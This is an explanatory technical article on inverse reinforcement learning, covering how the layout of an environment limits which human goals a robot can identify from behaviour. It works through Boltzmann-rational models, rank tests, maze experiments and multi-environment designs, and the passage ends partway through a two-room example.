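# How the environment limits which human goals can be identified from behaviour

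## Why the same behaviour can fit many goals

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. A robot that shares a workbench or a kitchen with people needs it to anticipate the next few seconds, so that it can fetch one part while a colleague reaches for another, and to learn lasting preferences that will still hold after somebody moves the furniture. Economists and machine-learning researchers study closely related problems and have produced many methods, all of which depend on what the person had the chance to do. Where the surroundings leave only one sensible way to move, people with different goals move alike, and a better algorithm cannot distinguish their goals.

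*Workspace Optimization Techniques to Improve Prediction of Human Motion During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Tung and Roncone, 2024) uses the example of a person reaching for a blue cube, one of several on a table, with a robot arm on the other side. It shows that the person's natural reach does not reveal which cube they want, and that the hand would have to take a roundabout route to make the choice clear. If a red cube stands behind the blue one, on the same line from the shoulder, the hand follows the same path to either cube until the last few centimetres.

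The robot can tell which cube a person wants once they grasp it, but by then it may be too late for the robot to help. In the turn-taking task in *Improving Human Legibility in Collaborative Robot Tasks through Augmented Reality* (2023), the robot keeps a probability for each cube and starts to move only once it is sufficiently confident, so it waits for as long as it is unsure. Longer tasks extend the wait when different goals share the same steps. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, give the examples of pancakes and muffins, which both require mixing and pouring batter, and of a chair and a stool, which are assembled in much the same way.

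Watching a person cross a room may not reveal their goal, however many times we watch. Suppose a person walks from the door to a desk, and the shortest route passes a window. Their goal could be the desk alone, or the desk plus a mild liking for the window that is too weak to make them stop there today. Both goals produce exactly the same walk. A robot that wrongly infers the desk alone will still predict every later walk in that room correctly. Its prediction will fail if the desk is moved to the far end of the building and the person stays by the window instead.

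### Environments, policies and rewards

The usual mathematical model for such scenes is the Markov decision process, which represents choices one step at a time. Its environment consists of the states (for example, the squares of floor where the person can stand), the actions available in each state, and what each action leads to. The environment does not include what the person wants. The layout, meaning the physical arrangement of objects, walls and furniture, determines part of the environment, because a wall between two squares prevents a step from one to the other. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, including squares the person did not cross on the recorded walk.

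A reward function represents the person's wants as numbers. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) uses R(s) for the reward for arriving in state s. The desk might be worth 1, the window 0.3 and bare floor 0. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. With γ at 0.9, a desk ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of its full value. An agent is whoever acts, and an optimal agent follows a policy that maximises the expected sum of these discounted rewards.

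Listing a reward value for every state is impractical when the state includes the angle of each joint in an arm. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) instead writes the reward as a weighted sum of known features. A feature is a measurable property of a movement or state, and the robot has to learn its weight. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses this form for a robot that learns to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table with a laptop on it. The features include the tilt of the cup and its distance to the laptop. The person supplies demonstrations, which are example runs of the task, and the robot looks for weights that would explain them.

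Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) called its central difficulty degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The robot can use its data to narrow the possibilities to this set, but no further.

More recordings of the same kind may not narrow the set of goals that fit the behaviour. Kang (2026) explains why in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. If two reward functions lead to the same policy in the same environment, the recordings have the same distribution under both, so no estimator can separate them using those recordings alone. A reward function is identifiable only if unlimited observation of the allowed kind would single it out, apart from differences that never affect behaviour.

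### A person who mostly chooses well

People do not always take the best path, and a robot that assumed they did would discard the true goal at the first stumble. Much of the literature therefore models the person as Boltzmann-rational, which means that the person picks better options more often, according to the formula

P(path) ∝ exp(β × reward(path)).

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing the expression by its sum over all the paths the person could have taken gives a probability. β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. β = 0 makes every path equally likely, and an infinite β leaves only optimal behaviour (*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, 2024). Suppose two routes lead to the blue cube, and the shorter has a reward of −10 while the longer, which takes more effort, has a reward of −11. The person takes the shorter route about 73% of the time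 at β = 1 and about 99% of the time at β = 5.

A variant of the model gives a probability for each action. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) writes it as P(action) ∝ exp(β × Q), where Q is the discounted reward the person can expect from taking that action and then behaving optimally. Q contains a fixed discount factor, so a robot that uses this version assumes a particular level of patience before observing any of the person's behaviour.

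With either version, the robot can use Bayes' rule. It multiplies its prior probability for each candidate goal by the probability of the observed path under that goal, then rescales the results so they sum to 1. If each available path is as likely under one goal as under another, observing the path doesn't change the odds between those two goals.

The layout of the environment determines which paths a person could have taken, and inferring their goals depends on comparing the path they chose with those alternatives. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) illustrates this on a small grid with a rug, where the unknown weights are for avoiding the rug, keeping it clean and reaching a goal square. If a person chooses between two paths that both end at the goal, their choice gives no evidence about how much they value reaching it. A freely demonstrated path does give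 such evidence, because the person could have taken a path that ended elsewhere.

By the same reasoning, a layout can hide a preference completely. Let the reward be w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂, where φ₁ is the length of a path, φ₂ is its closeness to the laptop, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights. Suppose the laptop is so far into a corner that every available path has the same closeness, c. The factor exp(β × w₂ × c) then appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. The formula therefore predicts the same movements whether or not the person wants to avoid the laptop. Merker and colleagues likewise conclude that if a demonstration does not exercise a feature, any value of that feature's weight gives the same likelihood. They count the layout as one of several causes. A demonstrator who is busy keeping the cup upright may also neglect the laptop, and the robot cannot tell from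 the paths alone whether the person neglected it or doesn't care about it.

Features that rise and fall together cause a related problem. If closeness to the laptop always equals closeness to the table edge, only the sum of the two weights affects the probabilities, so every way of dividing that sum between laptop and edge fits equally well. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) describes a practical case. A person who drags a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture. When the researchers set a cup beside the laptop, none of the models they trained on such drags linked the preference to the laptop, and all of them heavily penalised the area where the two objects had first stood. The researchers generated the drags themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how ordinary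 users push an arm. But the ambiguity comes from where the objects stood, so it would also arise if a user pushed the arm in the same way.

The Boltzmann formula only roughly describes how people choose. Bobu (2020), in *LESS is More*, points out that it comes from econometrics, where people choose among separate options, whereas arm movements form a continuum. If a robot represents the left route round a table with ten nearly identical paths and the right route with one, all equally good, the formula predicts that the person will go left ten times out of eleven.

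Evidence on how much such faults matter is mixed. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) found in its experiments that people were generally close enough to optimal for a related model to be useful, while *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* describes the mismatch with real behaviour as a bottleneck for robots that collaborate with people. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that as the rationality level β that a robot assumes goes up, the robot concentrates its probability on fewer reward functions. It also proves that after the person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially with the assumed β. If β is set too high, the robot can therefore assign high probability to one goal when the person's behaviour does not justify it.

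### Two rewarding squares in a maze

Amin and Singh make the problem of the desk and the window precise with a small maze. Their agent can move in four directions or stay put, and it always behaves optimally. In the first maze, it takes the shortest path to a square called x from wherever it starts. The observed policy fits two explanations. There may be a large reward at x and none anywhere else. Or there may also be a smaller reward at a square called y, so that the agent goes through y whenever one of the shortest paths to x does.

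The observer in this example knows what the agent would do from every square. Amin and Singh concede that this is often too much to assume, since a real observer usually sees only some paths. Even with this knowledge, the observer can't tell whether the agent values y, provided the agent never makes mistakes. A Boltzmann-rational agent that valued y would stray through it slightly more often than one that didn't. In principle, an observer with enough recordings and the right β could detect the difference without changing the walls, but a robot in somebody's home is unlikely to have both.

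Amin and Singh then rearrange the walls, and the observer infers from the agent's behaviour in this second maze that y is rewarding. For example, the new walls could cut off part of the maze from x. If the agent walks to y from every square in that part and stops there, it presumably finds y rewarding. This isn't certain, because an agent with no interest in any of the squares it can reach might end up anywhere, including y.

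In a third maze the agent heads for y when y is at most 4 steps away and x at least 11, and this puts a number on y. The closest call is the one between exactly 4 steps and exactly 11. Assume that the agent stays where it arrives, and ignore any rewards on the way. An agent that goes to x collects R(x) at step 11 and again at every later step, which adds up to

R(x) × (γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + …) = R(x) × γ¹¹ / (1 − γ).

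Going to y yields R(y) × γ⁴ / (1 − γ) by the same sum. The agent prefers y, so R(y) × γ⁴ is greater than R(x) × γ¹¹, and dividing gives

R(y) / R(x) > γ⁷.

With γ at 0.9, y must be worth more than about 0.48 times x. This lower bound drops to about 0.21 with γ at 0.8, the value in Amin and Singh's simulations, and rises to 0.93 for a very patient agent with γ at 0.99. An impatient agent will settle for a poor square nearby, so its choice of y is weaker evidence that y is valuable. Amin and Singh treat the discount factor as a known part of the environment. An observer who has to guess it learns from the third maze that y has some value, but learns little about how much.

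The first maze gives an upper bound on R(y) / R(x), because the agent leaves y to reach x. If x is k steps from y, leaving is the better choice only when R(y) / R(x) is at most γ to the power k − 1. For example, if k is 3 and γ is 0.9, the ratio is at most 0.81, and the two mazes together place it between 0.48 and 0.81. More observations of the agent in the first maze would not have produced the lower bound.

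### Ambiguity that another environment removes

Amin and Singh call the doubt about y in the first maze experimental unidentifiability. It arises because the observer watched the agent only in that maze, and observing it in a different maze can remove the doubt. They contrast this with representational unidentifiability, which remains in every environment. For example, multiplying all the rewards by ten does not change what an optimal agent does in any maze, just as listing prices in cents instead of dollars does not change what a shopper buys. Which other differences in rewards remain hidden in every environment depends on the model of the person.

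The figures from the mazes already have this permanent ambiguity. They are ratios, so they don't give an absolute value for either square, and they make sense only because bare floor counts as zero. If the rewards are 1 for x, 0.5 for y and 0 for the floor, adding 1 to each leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged but raises y from half the value of x to three quarters. The mazes determine only how much greater the reward for y is than the reward for bare floor, relative to the same difference for x.

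To remove the other kind of ambiguity, an observer must be able to change the environment or wait for it to change. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can impose any environment can eliminate experimental unidentifiability to any desired precision. Under a related model, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) finds that two environments are typically enough. Real observers have less freedom. Someone who can only add walls to a maze cannot enable the agent to move from the bottom corner to the top in one step. A robot in a rented kitchen cannot move the sink, so if distinguishing two of the tenant's goals requires a different sink arrangement, the robot will be unable to tell them apart for as long as it works there.

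## Testing what one layout can and cannot show

Before watching anybody, a robot can work out which goals it couldn't identify from a person's behaviour in a given layout. It needs only a description of what the person could do there and what they might want. The procedure has four steps.

1. List the candidate goals, or the features whose weights are unknown.
2. List the feasible behaviours, such as every route to the desk.
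3. Compute what each candidate goal predicts. For an optimal person this is the best route, or several routes if they tie. For a Boltzmann-rational person it is a probability for every route.
4. Find the goals that predict the same thing. No amount of watching in this layout will separate them.

With two or three named goals, the robot can compare the movements it predicts for each goal one by one. The predicted movements towards the blue cube and the red cube behind it differ only in the last few centimetres. Worst-case distinctiveness measures this kind of delay as the largest number of steps a person can take along a best path before their goal is certain. When the goals are weights on features, there are infinitely many candidates, so the robot needs algebra to compare them.

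Step 2 is harder than it looks. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews how transport researchers infer travellers' preferences from their routes. A road network contains an enormous number of overlapping paths, and the researcher doesn't observe which of them the traveller considered. Listing the wrong paths can bias the inferred preferences. Similarly, suppose the robot in a kitchen lists a route along the wall, but a box blocks that route. The person never takes it, and the robot infers that they strongly dislike whatever stands beside it. Some transport models avoid listing whole routes by giving a probability to each next step, but the researcher still has to specify which steps are possible.

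### When the person always chooses the best action

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. In the notation of Amin and Singh, a policy π is optimal for the reward R exactly when, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R is the list of rewards for arriving in each state. P_a is a table whose row for each state gives the probabilities of where action a leads from there. P_π is the same kind of table for the actions the policy takes. I is the identity matrix. The inequality must hold in every row.

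In the inequality, the expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, which is the expected discounted reward from starting in each state and following the policy. Multiplying it by P_a gives the reward the person can expect if they take action a once and then follow the policy. The inequality therefore means that, in every state, the observed action does at least as well as trying another action once and then returning to the policy. If no single departure increases the expected reward, no series of departures does either. Oh's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition from the rule that an optimal action maximises the present reward plus the discounted future reward. In that derivation, the present reward depends only on the person's current state, so it is the same for every action and drops out.

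Suppose three squares lie in a row: a window, a door and a desk. At each time step, the person can stay or move to a neighbouring square. They always walk to the desk and stay there. Each time step at the desk is worth 1, at the door 0 and at the window w, with γ at 0.9. Arriving at the desk is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, which is 10. Arriving at the door is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and arriving at the window is worth w + 0.9 × 9 = w + 8.1. A person at the window moves to the door instead of staying, so 9 must be at least w + 8.1, and w can be at most 0.9. Their other choices don't limit w any further, so the person may hate the window or like it almost as much as the desk.

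Each inequality is linear in R, so the rewards that satisfy it lie on one side of a flat boundary. The reward functions that satisfy every inequality form the consistent set, meaning all those that fit the behaviour observed so far. With upper and lower limits on the rewards, this set is a solid with flat faces. It always contains the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is then equally good. Replacing "at least as well" with "strictly better" would exclude the zero reward, but would still allow a reward of 0.001 for the desk and zero for everything else.

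The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls solutions such as the zero reward silly, and says Ng and Russell therefore added a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. As Amin and Singh write it, the rule chooses the rewards with the largest margin between the observed action and the next best, after subtracting a penalty of λ times the size of the rewards. In the row of three squares, with the desk and the door fixed at 1 and 0, the rule gives the window the lowest value allowed if λ is below 1, and 0 if λ is above 1. The person's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the analyst's choice of λ.

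Amin and Singh measured how wrong such a choice can be. They simulated an agent on a grid of 100 squares, one of them worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest 0. They applied the rule separately to each of 100 random mazes, with a range of penalties. Even in the best case, the estimate for at least one square was typically wrong by more than 5. Such errors may not matter for a robot that only has to copy the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng designed their method to match the expert's performance and do not guarantee that it recovers the expert's true reward.

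### The rank test for a Boltzmann-rational person

A person who sometimes takes the second-best route reveals more, because how often they do so depends on how much worse it is. Write φ(A) for the list of features of route A and w for the list of weights. The reward of route A is then w·φ(A), which means each weight times its feature, added up. When we divide the Boltzmann probability of one route by that of another, the shared sum over all routes cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

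ln(P(B) / P(A)) = β × w·(φ(B) − φ(A)).

The robot gets the left side by counting how often the person takes each route. If β is known, the robot learns, for every pair of routes, the value of w along the difference between their features. It learns nothing else, because these ratios determine all the probabilities.

To test a layout, we choose one route for reference, subtract its features from those of every other route, and write the differences as the rows of a table. The rank of the table is the largest number of rows we can pick so that none is a linear combination of the others. If the rank equals the number of features, the choice frequencies determine every weight. If it is smaller, the robot can change the weights in some direction without changing any prediction. With m routes there are m − 1 differences, so a layout with three routes can determine at most two weights.

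The robot can run the test in advance because the true weights do not appear in the table. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that the directions in which the weights can change undetected do not depend on the true weights, even in a much more general setting than a short list of routes. In their model, the person acts step by step, outcomes can be random and positions can be continuous.

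The test doesn't depend on why the person's choices vary. Kang derives the Boltzmann formula in two ways. In the version from economics, the person always picks the best option, but has momentary reasons that the observer can't see. In the version from machine learning, the person values some variety for its own sake. With matching units, both versions predict the same behaviour, so an observer can't use recordings to tell which one is correct.

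### One person and three layouts

Suppose a person carries a tray past a laptop and a cup, and the robot has to infer the person's weights for three features: the length of the route, its nearness to the laptop and its nearness to the cup. Higher feature values mean longer or nearer. In layout 1 the cup is beside the laptop, and in layout 2 it is elsewhere. In layout 3 the laptop is by the longer of two routes. The last three columns of the table give the choice frequencies at β = 1 for three possible people, with their weights in brackets in the order length, laptop, cup. A negative weight means the person avoids the feature.

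| Layout | Route (length, laptop, cup) | Avoids laptop, dislikes distance (−1, −2, 0) | Avoids cup, dislikes distance (−1, 0, −2) | Avoids laptop, ignores distance (0, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2, 2) | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | (2, 1, 1) | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 1 | (3, 0, 0) | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | (1, 2, 0) | 9% | 98% | 9% |
| 2 | (2, 1, 2) | 24% | 0.7% | 24% |
| 2 | (3, 0, 1) | 67% | 1.8% | 67% |
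| 3 | (1, 0, 0) | 99.3% | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | (2, 2, 0) | 0.7% | 27% | 12% |

In layout 1, subtracting the shortest route from the others gives (1, −1, −1) and (2, −2, −2). The second row is twice the first, so the rank is 1. If the person's true weights are (−1, −2, 0), the robot learns only that

w_length − w_laptop − w_cup = 1.

All three people in the table satisfy this equation, and they behave identically.

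Moving the cup gives the differences (1, −1, 2) and (2, −2, 1), which have rank 2. The frequencies in layout 2 show that w_length − w_laptop is 1 and that w_cup is 0, which rules out the person who avoids the cup. Adding the row from layout 1 leaves the combined rank at 2, because that row is the difference between the two new ones. Length and laptop are still confounded (the robot can't separate their effects) because they add up to 3 on every route in both layouts. Raising both weights by the same amount raises every route's score equally, so the robot can't tell a person in a hurry who strongly avoids the laptop from a person with plenty of time who mildly avoids it.

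Layout 3 breaks the tie because the longer route is now also the one near the laptop. The difference between its two routes is (1, 2, 0), which brings the combined rank to 3. This adds the equation w_length + 2w_laptop = −5, which together with the results from layout 2 gives weights of −1, −2 and 0. Layout 3 alone could not have determined all three weights, since its two routes give only one equation. Layouts 2 and 3 would have been enough without layout 1.

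### When β is unknown or the person makes no mistakes

The choice frequencies depend on β and the weights only through their product. A person with β = 2 and weights (−0.5, −1, 0) would produce the same table as the person with β = 1 and weights (−1, −2, 0). A robot that doesn't know β can therefore recover the ratios between the weights but not their size. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting the equivalent quantity to 1 and measuring rewards in the resulting units.

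This works only if β stays the same across layouts. If the person takes more care in layout 3 than in layout 2, the robot can't put the two equations in the same units. From layout 3 it learns only that w_length + 2w_laptop is negative. The weights (1, −2, 0) then fit as well as (−1, −2, 0), so the robot can't determine whether the person likes or dislikes a longer walk.

The behaviour of an exactly optimal person reveals even less. With weights (−1, −2, 0), they always take the longest route in layouts 1 and 2 and the shorter route in layout 3, so the robot gets inequalities on the weights instead of equations. Even if it knew the weights for length and laptop, the weight for the cup could lie anywhere from −2 to 1. The robot therefore can't tell whether the person avoids the cup or seeks it out, even though the combined rank is 3.

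### Rewards collected step by step

When the model gives a probability for each action rather than each route, the same kind of test applies, but the robot must allow for one more hidden change to the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) describes this change, which researchers call reward shaping, as raising the reward now and lowering it one step later. For example, a change could subtract 0.9 from the reward for every step that ends in the kitchen and add 1 for every step that starts there. When γ is 0.9, the addition comes one step after the subtraction and exactly offsets it. Only a person who begins in the kitchen gains anything, and they gain the same amount whatever they do next.

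If the reward can take any value for each action in each state, shaping leaves one free number per state. In a maze of 100 squares with five actions in each, 100 of the reward's 500 dimensions remain undetermined, however long the robot watches. Van der Laan and colleagues show that an analyst can still compare the value of two policies in the same environment by using the logarithm of the observed action probabilities in place of the reward, since shaping changes both values by the same amount.

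Recovering the reward itself requires an extra assumption. Economists often fix the reward of one reference action in each state, for instance by setting the reward for doing nothing to zero. A robot can instead assume that the reward depends only on where the person is. Under this second assumption, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* gives the exact condition for one environment to suffice, which Rolland and colleagues express as the rank of a matrix. The matrix has a row for each state and action, containing that action's next-state probabilities minus those of a reference action in the same state. The reward is identifiable up to an added constant exactly when the rank is one less than the number of states.

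The row of three squares with the window, door and desk passes this test, with a rank of 2. Unlimited watching of a Boltzmann-rational person with known β and γ would determine how much the window is worth compared with the desk and the door. The optimal person in the same row revealed only an upper limit of 0.9. A locked door across a room lowers the rank by one, because the person can never choose between the two halves. The test also detects gaps that are easy to miss on a floor plan. If a floor is tiled like a chessboard and the person must step to a neighbouring tile at every turn, they alternate between black and white whatever they want, so their behaviour never shows how much they prefer one colour to the other.

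For a reward built from features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's earlier *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that one environment is enough if no combination of the features amounts to a shaping. Without safety constraints, its condition is

rank[Φ, E − γP] = rank Φ + rank(E − γP),

where Φ has a row for each state and action and a column for each feature, and the columns of E − γP generate all the possible shapings. If the columns of Φ are also independent of each other, the weights are unique as well as the reward.

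### Signs of trouble in a layout

A robot can spot many failures without computing a rank. The simplest is a feature that has the same value on every feasible route, like the laptop in the far corner, whose column in the table of differences contains only zeros. (Even where a feature varies, its weight can stay hidden if the person doesn't pay attention to it.) The same failure occurs with features that the person can't influence. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is not identifiable if the state includes a variable that changes independently of everything else, such as the weather. A cook's behaviour doesn't reveal a preference for working on sunny days if nothing they do affects the sun.

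A fixed relationship between features is harder to spot when it involves more than two of them. Suppose the features are the minutes a person spends at the counter, the sink and the table during a three-minute recording, and the feasible routines are (2, 1, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (0, 2, 1). The correlation between each pair of features is only −0.5, but the three always add up to 3, so adding the same amount to all three weights doesn't change any prediction. A robot that checked only pairs of features would miss this.

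If the person never enters part of the room, the robot may be able to rule out fewer rewards. Under Amin and Singh's definition, an observer who has seen only some paths must keep every reward for which the observed behaviour is part of some optimal policy. In the row of three squares, suppose the robot has seen the person walk only from the door to the desk. It doesn't know whether the person would leave the window if they started there. Staying at the window is optimal if w is at least 0.9, and going from the door to the desk is still optimal as long as w is no more than 1, so the upper limit on w rises from 0.9 to 1.

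A Boltzmann-rational person takes every feasible path with some probability, so they will eventually visit any corner they can reach. If they haven't visited a reachable corner yet, that is weak evidence that they don't much like it. If a locked gate closes the corner off, the lack of visits is no evidence of whether they like it.

### Too few observations, or the wrong layout

The robot can use the rank test to decide whether to keep watching. In layout 1, the standard error of its estimate of w_length − w_laptop − w_cup is about 0.15 after 100 walks and about 0.08 after 400. With enough walks, the robot can make this estimate as precise as it needs, but it learns nothing about how to divide the total among the three features. If it uses Bayes' rule, it will still report a probability for each division, but those probabilities will come from its prior.

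Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this pattern. When no direction is hidden, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n once the number of recorded runs, n, is large enough. They also prove that no estimator can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor when the surroundings respond predictably and the model of the person is correct. Their measure of error gives little importance to directions that barely affect behaviour, and it would ignore hidden ones. Their results are purely theoretical and leave open how well the rates carry over to practical problems.

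A layout can pass the rank test and still require many recordings to separate two goals. In layout 3, the person with weights (−1, −2, 0) takes the longer route about once in 149 walks. Forty walks without the longer route are enough to make (0, −1, 0) look unlikely, since a person with those weights would avoid it in all forty less than 1% of the time. But (−3, −4, 0) also agrees with everything in layouts 1 and 2, and a person with those weights would take the longer route in layout 3 only about once in 60,000 walks. The robot needs about 450 recordings to have a 95% chance of seeing a longer walk, which would be evidence against (−3, −4, 0).

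Small measuring errors can also make a layout look adequate when it cannot identify the weights. Rolland and colleagues warn that a rank is very sensitive to such errors, and prove a separate condition for environments that the observer knows only approximately. Suppose the robot measures the cup's nearness on the shortest route in layout 1 as 2.1 instead of 2. The rank rises from 1 to 2, so the weight for the cup appears identifiable. But after 100 walks its standard error would be about 5.4, while the weights are no larger than 2. Reducing that standard error to 0.5 would take more than 11,000 walks. If the extra 0.1 was only a measuring error, the robot would learn nothing about the cup from those walks. So it should also check how large the independent differences are compared with its measuring errors.

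## Watching the same person in several environments

Each environment in which the robot watches a person gives it a set of reward functions consistent with what the person did there. If the person's goals stay the same, the true reward must be in every set, so the robot can discard any reward function that is missing from one. How many it can discard depends on the environments. Watching again in the same room may rule out nothing more, while rearranging the maze walls was enough to show that square y was rewarding. As far as Amin and Singh knew, they were the first to let the observer in inverse reinforcement learning choose the next environment.

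### An experimenter who can set any dynamics

Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who completely controls where each action leads. Their algorithm finds the reward of every state on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, and it needs only two actions.

The experimenter first pairs up the states and builds an environment in which the agent can either stay where it is or move to the other state in its pair. An agent that stays in s when it could move to s′ shows that R(s) is at least R(s′). With 100 states, one environment compares 50 pairs and leaves 50 candidates for the best state. The next environments leave 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1, so seven environments are enough to find it. Finding the worst state takes at most seven more.

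In the algorithm's next step, the experimenter turns the best and worst states into traps that the agent can never leave. In every other state, the agent can either stay for certain or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The gamble is worth 1 − α on the 0-to-1 scale. If the window is worth 0.3, then when the agent is at the window it takes a gamble worth 0.5, refuses one worth 0.25 and takes one worth 0.375, which places the window's value between 0.25 and 0.375. Each further environment halves this interval. Since every state can have its own α, the experimenter can search for all 98 remaining values at once, and six environments are enough to estimate each one to within 0.01. The whole algorithm takes about 20 environments.

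In general, the number of environments grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the largest error allowed. Doubling the number of states adds about one environment to each of the searches for the best and worst states. Halving the error adds one round of gambles.

The discount factor γ does not affect any of these choices. Staying and gambling both yield rewards at every step from the next one onwards, so changing γ scales both totals equally. In the maze with x and y, the bound on y depended heavily on γ because the two squares were at different distances.

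Amin and Singh themselves consider it unrealistic for an observer to have so much influence over an environment. The algorithm also needs to see the agent's choice in every state, and it assumes that the agent never errs. A single mistaken choice sends the search into the wrong half of the interval, and the algorithm never goes back. A person who dislikes risk would also refuse gambles that an agent maximising expected reward would take, which would make the middling states look better than they are.

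### Choosing from a limited menu

An experimenter who can only add walls has a limited choice of environments. Amin and Singh measure progress by how much the experimenter has reduced the volume of the consistent set. Under their greedy rule, the experimenter calculates how much volume watching the agent in each available environment is guaranteed to remove, whichever remaining reward is the true one. The experimenter then picks the environment with the largest guaranteed removal, watches the agent there, shrinks the set and repeats.

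The rule looks only one step ahead, but Amin and Singh prove that it cannot fall far behind a perfect plan. Let OPT_n be the largest volume that any strategy can guarantee to remove with n environments. As long as the greedy rule has removed less than this, some environment on the menu guarantees to remove at least 1/n of the shortfall. Each greedy choice therefore multiplies the shortfall by at most 1 − 1/n, and it falls to ε or less after

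n × ln(OPT_n / ε)

environments. If the perfect plan uses 5 environments and we accept a shortfall of 1% of the original volume, the greedy rule needs at most about 23.

Volume is an imperfect measure of what the robot still has to learn. For two weights, a consistent set that is 1 long and 0.01 wide has the same area as a square with sides of 0.1. The long, thin set leaves one combination of the weights almost undetermined, which could matter to the robot even though the area is small.

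Amin and Singh tested the greedy rule on the same 10 × 10 grid, where the best single maze had left an error of more than 5. The experimenter could build walls and saw the agent's choice in every square. After 25 rounds of the greedy rule, each with a new maze, the largest error averaged 0.27 over 20 simulations. The better of two methods that drew mazes at random reached 0.97 after 25 rounds, which the greedy rule had reached after 16. An error of 0.27 is small enough to distinguish all five squares worth 1 from bare floor, whereas with an error close to 1, one of them can be indistinguishable from it.

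Amin and Singh tested an approximation of the rule because the exact calculation was impractical, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to these results. In each round, they drew ten random mazes and chose among them using 1,000 sampled rewards. Choosing the best of ten still worked better than taking a maze at random. The random methods also appeared to stop improving, possibly because they had already extracted all the information that typical random mazes provide.

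### When two environments are enough

The agent in these mazes never errs, so the observer gets only inequalities from each one. A Boltzmann-rational person also shows how much better one action is than another, and the observer may then need only two environments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* derives this for a person who plans ahead and values some variety in their choices. Let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s, and π(a | s) the probability that the person takes it. Let v(s) be the total discounted value that the person expects from state s onwards. Then

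r(s, a) = (1/β) ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state).

The robot can estimate the probabilities from its recordings, but it can't observe v. The paper proves that for any choice of v, the formula gives exactly one reward function, and that this reward function produces the observed behaviour. Recordings from one environment therefore leave one number per state undetermined, which is the same ambiguity that reward shaping creates.

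An action's probability depends on its immediate reward plus the value of where it leads, and behaviour in one environment reveals only the combined effect. In a second environment, the same action may lead somewhere else. If its immediate reward is unchanged, any change in the person's behaviour comes from the value of where actions lead, so the robot can begin to separate that value from the immediate reward.

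To do so, the robot writes the formula once for each environment. The reward on the left is the same both times, so the two right-hand sides must be equal, which gives a linear equation for every state and action. The unknowns are the values v in each environment. With |S| states, that makes 2|S| unknowns. One of them always remains free, because adding a constant to every reward changes no behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is identifiable up to that constant exactly when a stacked matrix has rank 2|S| − 1. For each action a, the matrix has a block of rows

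[I − γP_a, I − γ′P′_a],

where P_a is the table of next-state probabilities, as before, and the primes mark the second environment.

The condition is easy to check by computer, and it often held in their simulations. The rank was 35, which is 2 × 18 − 1, in all 100 random cases with 18 states and five actions. On a grid of 100 squares, lowering the probability that an action would fail and send the agent to a random neighbouring square from 40% to 20% was enough, without moving any walls.

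### Two rooms and a door that sticks

Suppose a person moves between a hall and a study, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. At each step they can stay or switch rooms. A person who enjoys being in the study gets a reward of 1 for each step they choose to stay there, and 0 for everything else. A person who enjoys entering the study gets 9 for entering, −10 for leaving and 0 for staying in either room. The table shows how often each would try to switch rooms.

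| Environment | Where the person is | Enjoys being in the study | Enjoys entering the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door works | Hall | 67% | 67% |
| Door works | Study | 16% | 16% |
| Door sticks half the time | Hall | 65% | 82% |
| Door sticks half the time | Study | 17% | 7% |

While the door works, the two people behave identically. Staying leaves the person where they are, so its table is the identity matrix I. Switching has a table X that exchanges the two rooms. If the robot watches the same environment twice, its matrix has the rows

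[0.1I, 0.1I] and [I − 0.9X, I − 0.9X].

The right half copies the left, so the rank is 2. Identifying the reward up to a constant requires a rank of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

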